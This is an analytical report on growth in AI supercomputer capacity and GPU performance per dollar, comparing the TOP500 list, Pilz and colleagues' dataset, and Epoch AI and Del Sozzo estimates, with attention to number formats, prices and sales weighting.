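Pilz and colleagues tried to solve both problems by building their own dataset. They define an AI supercomputer as a set of AI chips on one campus that could support the training of large models. When it starts operating, it must also have at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer at that time, so the threshold rises as the leading systems get faster.

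To find such machines, the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked the resulting list of about 2,500 possible machines by hand. They added entries from the TOP500 list and Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, and two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for machines in China.

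The dataset has 501 machines from 2019 to 2025, plus 225 older ones. The researchers calculated each machine's speed from its number of chips and the manufacturer's theoretical figure, using 16-bit arithmetic by default. They then estimated growth rates from the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 – March 2025 | Growth factor a year | 90% confidence interval |
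|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Power requirement | 2.0 | 1.8–2.2 |
| 16-bit speed, company-owned machines | 2.7 | 2.5–2.9 |
| 16-bit speed, public machines | 1.9 | 1.6–2.2 |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year means a doubling every nine months and about 98-fold growth over five years. At its rate since November 2020, 1.42-fold a year, the TOP500 total would grow about sixfold in five years. Pilz and colleagues compare the 2.5-fold rate with growth in the fastest TOP500 machine rather than the total, using Benhari and colleagues' figure of 1.45-fold a year. That figure is too low for the No. 1 machine, which has averaged 1.68-fold a year since 1993, but even the higher average is far below 2.5-fold.

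Ownership explains much of the difference. In 2019 companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60%. By 2025 companies owned about 80% and the public sector about 15%. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines. The TOP500 covers publicly owned machines best, and their share of computing power fell over this period.

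Companies' spending is probably not the whole explanation, because the leading public machines in the dataset grew 1.9-fold a year, which is also faster than the TOP500 total. The switch from FP64 to 16-bit speeds may account for some of this, as may the choice of machines, since a group of leaders can grow faster than a list of 500.

#### How far to trust the growth rate

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, 5% of Google's H100s and none of Apple's. Government machines are easier to find than company ones, so the shift towards companies may be larger than it appears in the data. They could match about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a machine in the dataset.

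Low coverage matters less for the growth rate than for totals or market shares, because the rate depends only on the leading machines, which companies tend to publicise. But missing a few of those machines could still change the rate. The dataset has several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and the researchers could not tell whether they had missed comparable machines from the following years.

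The measured growth rate also depends on the starting point. The leading machine in January 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge, with a 16-bit speed of 3.46 exaFLOP/s. Colossus had 198 exaFLOP/s in March 2025, 57 times as much. That is growth of 1.9-fold a year, well below the headline rate of 2.5-fold, because Summit was far ahead of most machines of its time, while the trend line is fitted to the whole group of leaders. The 2.5-fold rate therefore describes the growth of the leading group, and the record itself will probably grow less evenly.

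The speeds are also theoretical, and a machine with a poor network or immature software can be much less useful for training than another with the same number of chips. Start dates are probably a few weeks or months late, because they often come from announcements. To protect their sources, the researchers have withheld their method for finding Chinese machines, so outsiders cannot easily repeat that part. The one-campus definition misses training runs that companies spread over several sites.

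Later data broadly support the study's trend. Extending 2.5-fold growth from Colossus gives a leading machine equal to about 920,000 H100s in November 2026. The two largest sites that Epoch AI tracked that month, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together had the equivalent of 2.12 million H100s, according to ITPro. The larger site therefore had at least 1.06 million, which is somewhat above the trend if the chips at each site can work as one machine.

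### Counting chips directly

Another approach is to count chips instead of whole machines. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by that of an H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

The number of H100-equivalents depends on the number format used. Pilz and colleagues give China's machines a combined 16-bit speed of 190 exaFLOP/s. An H100 runs at about 0.99 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so this equals about 190,000 H100-equivalents. The paper's main method instead uses each chip's speed in the fastest format it supports, down to 8 bits, and divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives only 110,000. Pilz and colleagues warn that H100-equivalents are not a standard measure and give only a general sense of scale.

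Epoch AI publishes two estimates of this kind. For chip sales, it works from chipmakers' financial reports, company statements and analysts' estimates. For data centres, it uses satellite images, building permits and company announcements to work out how much hardware each site can hold. ITPro reports the main results:

- In February 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.
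- In November 2026, the largest known AI data centres had 15.8 million H100-equivalents.
- At the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power.

Tom's Hardware instead puts the world's installed stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The two numbers cannot both be precise totals for November 2026, because the tracked sites hold only part of the world's stock. The world figure may date from the end of 2025, like the 71% estimate beside it. If the stock then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have reached about 35 million by November 2026. Until the dates are clear, it is safer to use 15.8 million as a lower bound.

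Any estimate of how much AI hardware the TOP500 leaves out is likely to have a wide margin of error. Pilz and colleagues found that public estimates of how many H100s Nvidia had made by the end of 2024 ranged from 2.5 to 4.5 million. Estimates for Google's TPUs were even less reliable, because Google kept the chips for its own use and published little about them.

Even a rough figure is enough for a comparison with the TOP500. In 16-bit arithmetic, 15.8 million H100s have a theoretical speed of about 15,600 exaFLOP/s, or 800 times the list's total of 19.57. This figure combines missing hardware with a change of number format, and Eagle's results make it possible to separate them. At Eagle's 38 teraFLOP/s per chip, 15.8 million H100s would reach about 600 exaFLOP/s on HPL:

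- Missing hardware: 600 ÷ 19.57 ≈ 31
- Number format, and theoretical rather than measured speed: 15,600 ÷ 600 ≈ 26
- Both together: 31 × 26 ≈ 800

The split is approximate because newer AI chips have less FP64 speed per H100-equivalent. The real stock would therefore score below 600 exaFLOP/s, and more of the gap would come from the number format. But both factors are large, and correcting for just one would leave the total far too low.

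### Are AI buyers crowding out supercomputer centres?

The list's compilers attribute the record-low turnover of November 2026 to the AI boom, not to slower technical progress. They say hyperscalers are buying so much memory and so many other components that other buyers struggle to get them.

Chip prices make this explanation plausible. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as US national laboratories, which receive large discounts. When a chipmaker can sell everything it makes, it has little reason to reserve stock for the customers who pay least. Laboratories may adapt by sharing machines with chipmakers, as with Lux. AMD helped to build Lux in a partnership with the US Department of Energy, and The Vanguard USA reports that about half of the machine's computing time will be available to AMD.

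However, turnover on the list was falling long before the AI boom, and after 2020 it was down to about 50 new machines per edition. In November 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, TOP500 reported the fewest new entries since 1993 and a flattening growth curve. The pandemic may have delayed some deliveries that year, but competition from AI companies can hardly have been the main cause. At most, that competition explains the latest fall, from about 50 new machines to 27.

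Some details of the November list also fit poorly with a severe shortage. The number of machines with GPUs or other accelerators rose from 275 to 291, so a fair number of centres were still getting them. The speed of the No. 50 machine rose by 12%. The list's compilers describe a mature phase in the deployment cycle, in which the top of the list won't change until the next generation of large machines arrives. Oak Ridge doesn't expect its next flagship, Discovery, until 2028. A gap between generations would leave the list with little change even if components were plentiful.

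Turnover could also fall because more owners keep their new machines off the list, even if nobody has gone without hardware. Evidence of late deliveries, cancelled orders or higher prices at supercomputer centres would help to tell these causes apart, but the compilers' statement, as ITPro and Tom's Hardware report it, relies mainly on the size of the AI market.

Forecasters normally treat faster growth in the TOP500 total as a sign of more computing power for AI. If crowding out is real, this assumption can seriously mislead them. Memory and chips are in limited supply, so when AI data centres buy more of them, supercomputer centres can buy fewer. Growth in the total can therefore slow because AI hardware is booming. In the year to November 2026 the total grew 31%, below its recent average, while AI chip sales grew several times as fast. A model fitted to earlier data would have predicted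 weaker growth in AI computing from this slowdown.

### The case for the list

The TOP500 still has advantages over the newer series. Its speeds are measured on machines that had to run without failure for the length of the test. The figures for AI supercomputers and chip stocks come from multiplying an estimated number of chips by an advertised speed, and nobody has shown that all of those chips work, or work together.

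The TOP500 list has also used one method since 1993, and its series includes the end of Dennard scaling, a global recession and the long slowdown after 2013. Pilz and colleagues' trend covers about six years, all during an extraordinary rise in AI investment, so it cannot show how hardware growth behaves in a slump. Owners of commercial databases of AI data centres charge for access, rarely disclose their methods and concentrate on current machines.

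The TOP500 publishes data on individual machines, so researchers can also use the list without relying on its total. The list was among Pilz and colleagues' most important sources, and they calculated many machines' chip counts from the accelerator core counts it provides.

The TOP500 list seems to track gains in energy efficiency well. Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 each year. Using Benhari and colleagues' TOP500 data, they calculated that the efficiency of the most energy-efficient machines grew by a factor of 1.31 each year between 2013 and 2023. The periods and number formats differ, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that the list's machines gained efficiency at about the same pace as AI supercomputers, and that AI computing grew faster mainly because companies kept doubling the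 electricity and money they put into each machine.

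## What GPU performance per dollar means

Much of the growth in AI computing has come from bigger budgets, so a forecaster also needs to know how much speed a given budget buys. GPU performance per dollar is meant to measure this, but the term covers many ratios. Two people who quote it may be using different performance measures, prices and sets of chips, and they may treat inflation differently.

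Our World in Data divides a GPU's 32-bit speed by its launch price. PassMark, which makes benchmarking software, ranks graphics cards in its *Price Performance* chart (2025) by graphics score divided by the lowest current shop price. Epoch AI adds up the speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid.

| Series | Performance | Price | Chips | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
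| Our World in Data | Theoretical FP32 speed | Launch price | GPUs used or designed for AI | 2024 dollars |
| PassMark | Graphics score (G3D Mark) | Lowest shop price | Graphics cards, best first | Not adjusted |
| Epoch AI | Bits × operations per second | Estimated purchase price | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | Late-2025 dollars |

### The measure of performance

Theoretical FP32 speed is available for almost every GPU since about 2006, which makes it convenient for comparisons over long periods. It measures a chip's ordinary cores, not the Tensor Cores that now do most of the arithmetic in AI training using lower-precision formats.

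FP16 speed with Tensor Cores is much closer to what AI developers use. But it jumps when a manufacturer first adds such circuits, and that jump can't be repeated. It also doesn't cover the newer 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

Total Processing Performance (TPP) puts all formats on one scale. It comes from US export law. The definition is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that controls exports of advanced chips:

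TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Chipmakers count each step as two operations in their datasheets, so TPP is the advertised speed in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits. An H100 runs at about 990 teraFLOP/s in FP16, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. BIS accepts only dense speeds. Nvidia's datasheets often list higher "sparse" speeds, which a chip reaches only when a set share of the data is zeros that it can skip.

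TPP weights a 4-bit operation at a quarter of a 16-bit one. That is too little for a developer who can train in 4 bits without losing accuracy. For a developer who needs 16 bits, TPP can overstate a chip's performance, because it counts the chip's fastest format in full whether or not anyone can use it.

The choice of performance measure can determine whether a new chip counts as progress. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia's GB300 has the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as its predecessor, the GB200, and improves only on 4-bit speed and memory. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs 10–20% more. The GB300 therefore delivers 9–17% less FP16 performance per dollar than the GB200, but 32% more TPP per dollar by Epoch AI's figures.

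G3D Mark is a score from PassMark's PerformanceTest, a program that people run on their own computers to measure how fast the graphics card draws three-dimensional scenes. PassMark reviews scores and prices daily. The score depends on the parts of a chip that draw images and reflects little or none of the chip's speed at matrix arithmetic, so two chips with the same G3D Mark can train a neural network at very different speeds.

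### The price

Launch list prices suit a historical series because they are fixed and fairly easy to look up. But they don't reflect later price changes, and most data-centre chips no longer have a list price. Epoch AI thinks the DGX A100 server, priced at $199,000 for eight GPUs in 2020, may have been Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a list price.

Street prices follow the market, so performance per dollar can change a lot while the hardware stays the same. On 26 November 2021, PassMark's *Video Card (GPU) Benchmark Charts* (2021) listed Nvidia's RTX 3060 Ti gaming card at $899.60, or 21.98 points per dollar. An undated edition of the same charts listed it at $509.99, or 38.64 points per dollar. The G3D Mark scores implied by these figures differ by less than 1%.

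For AI, the price bulk buyers pay is more relevant, but it is seldom public. Estimates for the H100 in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. The best direct evidence is Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Both numbers look rounded, and Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's revenue is nearly $30,000. Epoch AI also estimates that the generation's average price fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. That drop would raise performance per dollar by 20% even if the chips got no faster.

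Google's TPUs have had no market price, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the company that has the chips made. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. For the TPU v6e, Epoch AI estimates a manufacturing cost of $1,600–1,900 and a price to Google of about $4,100.

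This makes TPUs look much cheaper than Nvidia's chips, partly because the two prices include different profit margins. In late 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, the v6e offered 5.88 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100, and the GB300 2.33 times as much. Suppose Google's supplier had charged Nvidia's margin, which Epoch AI puts at about 75–80%. A chip that costs $1,750 to make would then sell for $7,000–8,750, and the v6e would offer only 2.8 to 3.4 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100. That would still be more than the GB300 offers, but by 20–50% instead of 150%.

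Google's own costs are the right basis for estimating how much computing Google can afford, while for a company that buys from Nvidia, the right basis is the sale price, which includes Nvidia's margin. Even without a technical advance, a performance-per-dollar series that mixes the two will rise when buyers switch to in-house chips, and any series based on sale prices will rise when competition forces Nvidia to accept less profit.

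The last option is the hourly rental price, which has the advantage of covering the server, electricity, networking and staff as well as the chip. But it also includes the cloud company's profit, and it changes with supply and demand, so a shortage can raise it even as the hardware improves.

### The set of chips

An average over all GPU models gives a card that sold ten thousand units the same weight as one that sold a million. Restricting the set to GPUs used for AI makes it more relevant, but the trend then partly reflects which chips laboratories choose to buy. Epoch AI collected 42 GPU models from 75 papers on landmark AI systems and had usable data for 26 of them. Price-performance appeared to improve faster in this group than among GPUs in general, though the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that AI laboratories had become willing to buy better GPUs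 over time.

A best-available series uses only the chip with the highest performance per dollar at each date. With launch prices, the series is a running record that rises only when a chip beats every earlier one, and it never falls. Chips that don't set a record have no effect on it, however widely they sell. A price entered far too low creates a false record that lasts until a later chip beats it.

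When the ratio is calculated from current shop prices, the best ratio can fall if a card sells out or its price rises. On Metaculus, the answer to the question about the best available GPU fell from 40.8 to below 40, the question's lower limit, and then rose to 80.1.

The record also depends only on the ratio of performance to price, so a slow card can hold it if the card is cheap enough. In PassMark's 2021 list, the RTX A6000, a workstation card, was about 14% faster than the RTX 3060 Ti but cost more than five times as much. It therefore had 4.52 points per dollar, about a fifth of the 3060 Ti's figure. Budget cards still lead in Tom's Hardware's *The GPU benchmarks hierarchy 2026* (2026), which names two gaming cards, AMD's RX 9060 XT 8GB and Nvidia's RTX 5060, as the best value for playing games at standard high-definition resolution.

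Such a card is nearly useless in a large training cluster, for several reasons:

- **Memory.** The RX 9060 XT 8GB has 8 gigabytes. The 550 billion weights of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra take up about 275 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so merely storing them would take 35 cards. Training needs much more space for the adjustments and intermediate results.
- **Connections.** Those 35 cards would have to exchange results constantly. Data-centre GPUs have dedicated high-speed links for this purpose, which gaming cards generally lack.
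- **Errors.** NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) explains that data-centre memory can detect and correct single flipped bits, and that this matters most in large clusters with long running times. A fault that spoils one frame of a game may ruin weeks of training.

Every extra card also needs a slot in a server, a power supply and cooling, so a cluster of cheap cards can cost more than its price per FLOP/s suggests. The cluster may also spend most of its time waiting for data.

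A sales-weighted series avoids these problems by counting each chip according to how much buyers spend on it. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where the sums run over all 24 chips. This equals the average of the chips' individual ratios, weighted by their shares of spending. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent about $60 billion. More than half of it went on the GB300, at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, and a quarter on the GB200, at 1.76 times. Including all the other chips, the average was 2.32.

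The TPU v6e had a far better ratio but only 3% of spending. A best-available series would have recorded its 5.88 and missed the rest of the market. The two methods also disagree about growth:

| TPP per dollar, relative to an H100 in 2025 | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best chip (TPU v6e) | 5.68 | 5.88 |
| Average of all spending | 1.03 | 2.32 |

The best ratio barely changed in those five quarters, while the sales-weighted average more than doubled as buyers replaced H100s with newer Nvidia chips. The average is the better guide for forecasting how much computing the AI industry will buy. Its history is short, because Epoch AI's sales data are too sparse before 2023, and it relies on estimates of both prices and quantities. A best-available series shows what is technically on offer, but it also needs care, because the v6e held the record for over a year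 while no outside company could buy one.

### Inflation

Most analysts convert prices to the dollars of a single year with the US Consumer Price Index (CPI), which tracks the cost of household goods and services. The choice of year changes the level of the series but not its growth rate. Adjusting for inflation does affect the growth rate, though only slightly over short periods. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series grew 49% a year with the adjustment and 45% without it.

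The inflation adjustment can also produce growth when a chip's price and performance haven't changed. Epoch AI uses one price for the TPU v6e throughout, so the rise from 5.68 to 5.88 comes entirely from the adjustment.

The CPI has little to do with computer chips, but Our World in Data's staff chose it to adjust their AI data after some debate. They chose it because no price index exists for AI goods and services, and because it shows what else the same money could have bought. An index of chip prices adjusted for speed would fall exactly as fast as performance per dollar rose, so dividing prices by it would remove the trend.

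### The P100 and the GB300

Two of Nvidia's data-centre chips show how much the measure of performance matters. The P100 came out in 2016, a year before Tensor Cores, and the GB300 came out in 2025. "GB300" here means one of the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, in 2025 dollars, and performs about 200 times as well, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective.

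A rough check supports the price ratio of 5.5. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Tesla P100 Specs* gives $5,699 for the P100. Epoch AI's range for the GB300 is $38,000–49,000, with a geometric mean of about $43,000. That is 7.6 times the P100's price before adjusting for inflation, and nine years of inflation account for the difference from 5.5.

The speeds come from Nvidia's specifications. NVIDIA (2016) gives 18.7 teraFLOP/s in FP16 for the version of the P100 that fits ordinary servers. For the GB300, NVIDIA publishes figures for the whole rack, so they have to be divided by 72, and most of the Tensor Core figures have to be halved because they are sparse speeds:

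360 petaFLOP/s ÷ 72 ÷ 2 = 2.5 petaFLOP/s in FP16

It is easy to forget to halve sparse speeds before comparing them with dense ones. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a dense 16-bit speed of 2.25 petaFLOP/s for the B200 beside a sparse speed of 5 petaFLOP/s for its successor, which makes the speed appear to double.

FP16 speed rose by a factor of 2,500 / 18.7 = 134 over the nine years. Dividing by the 5.5-fold rise in price gives a 24-fold gain in speed per dollar, so the doubling time is 9 × ln 2 / ln 24, or about 2.0 years.

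| Measure | P100 | GB300 | Gain | Gain per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (teraFLOP/s) | 4.67 | 1.39 | 0.30× | 0.05× | None: halves every 2.1 |
| FP32, ordinary cores (teraFLOP/s) | 9.34 | 83.3 | 8.9× | 1.6× | 13 |
| FP16, fastest circuits (teraFLOP/s) | 18.7 | 2,500 | 134× | 24× | 2.0 |
| TPP | 299 | 60,000 | 200× | 36× | 1.7 |
| Fastest operation in any format (teraFLOP/s) | 18.7 (FP16) | 15,000 (FP4) | 802× | 146× | 1.3 |

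For the same two chips and prices, the doubling time ranges from 1.3 to 13 years depending on the performance measure, and a dollar buys much less FP64 performance than it did in 2016. The table omits G3D Mark because neither chip is designed for graphics.

Particular design changes explain the differences between the rows. The combined speed of the ordinary cores increased by a factor of 8.9. The P100 ran FP16 on those same cores, two numbers at a time, for twice its FP32 speed, whereas the GB300's Tensor Cores run FP16 at 30 times its FP32 speed. That difference contributes another factor of 15, bringing the FP16 gain to a factor of 134 (8.9 × 15). The GB300's 4-bit circuits raise the gain in TPP by a further factor of 1.5, to 200. Counting a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one multiplies the gain by another four, to about 800.

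Epoch AI's 200-fold gain comes from comparing 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on the GB300, adjusting for the number of bits. The figure is reasonable for developers who can use 4-bit formats, but 134-fold is more accurate for anyone who trains in 16 bits.

The growth rate also depends on the starting chip. Raw FP16 speed doubled every 1.3 years from the P100 to the GB300, but every 1.9 years from the 2017 V100, which already had Tensor Cores, to the GB300. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend from the P100 therefore assumes that the one-off gain from Tensor Cores will repeat.

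Uncertainty about the GB300's price has a much smaller effect. The doubling time for FP16 per dollar stays between 1.9 and 2.0 years across Epoch AI's whole price range. Leaving out inflation would lengthen the TPP doubling time from 1.7 to 1.9 years.

### What every version leaves out

All the versions based on theoretical speed count a chip's memory in its price but not in its performance. For example, Nvidia's H200 is mainly an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory costs about $1,000 and would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual margin. The H200 would therefore look worse than the H100 in FLOP/s per dollar, yet at least one analyst expected it to outsell the H100 from mid-2024.

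Memory has also improved much more slowly than arithmetic. The P100 had 16 gigabytes of memory and could read 732 gigabytes a second. A GB300 has 278 usable gigabytes and reads 8,000 gigabytes a second. Over nine years, capacity per dollar has grown 3.2-fold and reading speed per dollar only twofold, while FP16 arithmetic per dollar has grown 24-fold. To keep its FP16 circuits busy, a P100 had to perform about 26 operations on each byte it read, and a GB300 has to perform over 300. Programs that can't perform that many operations per byte have gained far less than the usual ratios imply.

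Regulators also treat memory speed separately from processing performance. When BIS (2026) moved some chip exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review, it required a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed to 6,500 gigabytes a second.

A GPU's price does not include the server and network it runs in. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete eight-GPU H100 server, with some networking, costs 38% more than the GPUs alone. Other components therefore make up about 28% of the server's price, which excludes the building and the network that joins the servers. Epoch AI finds a broadly similar premium for the GB200. Leaving out these other components makes hardware look cheaper than it is, but does not distort the growth rate of performance per dollar if their share of the total stays constant.

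Electricity is a smaller but not trivial cost per chip. A GB300 can draw 1,400 watts, compared with 250 for the P100. Running a GB300 at full power for four years would take about 49,000 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $3,900, or 9% of the chip's price, excluding cooling. This cost also depends on how long the chip is in service, which a forecaster has to assume before converting FLOP/s per dollar into FLOP per dollar.

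Finally, theoretical speed does not account for utilisation. If a new generation doubles theoretical speed per dollar but utilisation falls from 50% to 30%, the buyer gets only 20% more useful computation per dollar.

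## How fast GPU performance per dollar has improved

Published estimates of how long GPU performance per dollar takes to double range from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The extremes come from early studies with little or faulty data. Larger studies since 2022 mostly find a doubling every two to two and a half years. Their results still differ, mainly because of how they treat Tensor Cores and low-precision number formats.

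### Early estimates

The first studies of computing power per dollar covered computers in general. Epoch AI's 2022 study of GPU prices cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found in 2001 that the number of instructions per second a dollar bought doubled every 1.6 years. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a doubling time of 1.7 years for instructions but 2.3 years for floating-point operations, so the result depended on how they measured performance.

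The first two estimates for GPUs disagreed widely. In 2018 Median Group estimated that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years. Epoch AI later found problems in the group's data, which the group corrected. In 2019 AI Impacts estimated doubling times of 4.4 years for FP32, 3.0 years for FP16, and 1.8 years for fused FP16 operations, which multiply and add in a single step, as Tensor Cores do. Epoch AI had little confidence in the 1.8-year figure because it was based on only nine data points.

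### Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs

For its own estimate, Epoch AI combined the Median Group's data on 223 GPUs with another dataset of 413. It removed duplicates and left out chips from before 2006, because most had no published theoretical speed and their designs predated general-purpose computing on GPUs. That left 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. The main analysis used theoretical FP32 speed.

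| Group | GPUs | Doubling time (years) | 95% confidence interval | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 | 33% |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 | 40% |
| Best value in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 | 26% |
| All with FP16 data | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 | 35% |

Performance per dollar improved more slowly for the best chips at each date than for GPUs in general. Epoch AI calls this difference statistically significant, although the two intervals overlap a little. The rate for all GPUs would therefore be too high for forecasts about the best available GPU.

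Epoch AI recommends a doubling time of about 2.5 years for GPU performance per dollar and considers anything below 2 or above 3 implausible. The full dataset gives the narrowest interval, and the faster rate for machine-learning GPUs may only reflect which chips laboratories chose to buy. To check whether GPUs with known prices were unusual, Epoch AI also examined a larger set of 1,848 GPUs, most without price data, and found that speed alone grew at about the same rate.

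The study's main weakness is its use of FP32, which leaves out Tensor Cores. Epoch AI justified this on the grounds that the FP16 trend was not significantly different. But the FP16 interval runs from 1.69 to 3.62 years, so a large difference could easily have gone undetected.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the FP32 performance per dollar of AI chips specifically doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9. The estimate covers 33 chips and uses a different kind of price. Epoch AI spread each chip's launch price over two years of use. For chips that companies could only rent, such as Google's TPUs, it took the cloud price and subtracted an assumed 40% profit margin.

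In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of leading AI chips had improved by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. It calculated the price per chip by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so the price includes the cost of connecting the chips.

### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that mixing gaming cards with AI chips hides the progress that AI developers have seen. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each property:

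Y = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year and e^β is the annual growth factor.

| Property | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 |
| FP64 speed, chips with many FP64 cores | 40% | 2.05 |
| FP64 speed, chips with few FP64 cores | 20% | 3.79 |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth (reading and writing speed) | 23% | 3.41 |
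| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 |
| Power | 5% | 15 |

Speed grew much faster than in Epoch AI's studies, but so did prices. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in FP16 and 31.3% in FP32, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. The FP16 rate is close to the one calculated from the table (1.62 / 1.15 = 1.41).

Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted trends to the top-performing GPU of each year. In this group, FP16 speed grew 68.7% a year and launch prices grew 22.7%, so speed per dollar grew 37.5% a year (1.687 / 1.227 = 1.375), slightly slower than for the whole range.

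Several choices in the study affect these rates:

- **Prices.** The researchers could find a launch price for only 68 of the 102 GPUs.
- **Inflation.** The prices are in the dollars of each year. With inflation of 2.5% a year, the FP16 rate would rise from 41% to about 44%.
- **Formats.** The FP32 series includes TF32, a Tensor Core format that stores numbers in only 19 bits. The FP16 series uses FP32 speeds for chips from before 2016, which had no FP16 circuits. Both series therefore include some gains from using fewer bits.

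### Sales-weighted estimates since 2023

The latest estimate is a sales-weighted series of TPP per dollar that Epoch AI published in 2026. It grew 49% a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

Growth was very uneven. The averages below are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price and follow from Epoch AI's spending data.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar |
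|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.27 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 |

Epoch AI found that average performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, when most spending went to H100s and H200s. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. In the last quarter of 2025, when those two chips already accounted for 79% of spending, it rose only about 2%.

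When a series grows in steps like this, a reliable trend requires data from several chip generations, and three years cover little more than one change of generation. The rate also depends on the method. Epoch AI's fitted line gives 49% a year, whereas comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%.

The GB300's 4-bit circuits account for part of the growth. The GB300 provides 2.33 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100, but only about 1.55 times as much FP16 performance per dollar. Using the lower figure for the GB300 and leaving the other chips unchanged reduces the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40%. On this measure, performance per dollar did not grow in the last quarter of 2025.

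### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Chips | Years | Measure of speed | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32, ordinary cores | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | FP32, ordinary cores | 39% | 2.1 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP32 or TF32, fastest circuits | 31% | 2.5 |
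| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16, fastest circuits | 41% | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, by sales | 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% | 1.7 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to two parts of Epoch AI's earlier work. Epoch AI includes many chips that few developers use and counts each one as much as a very popular chip when fitting the trend. It also fits separate trends for ordinary cores and Tensor Cores, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever is faster on each chip.

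These choices have a large effect on estimates of speed growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 speed grew 62% a year, compared with 36% in Epoch AI's data. The estimates for growth in performance per dollar are closer, at 41% and 30% for FP16 and 31% and 30% for FP32. Nvidia's data-centre chips gained speed faster than other chips, but their prices also rose faster. The choices therefore matter less to a forecaster who needs performance per dollar than the speed figures suggest.

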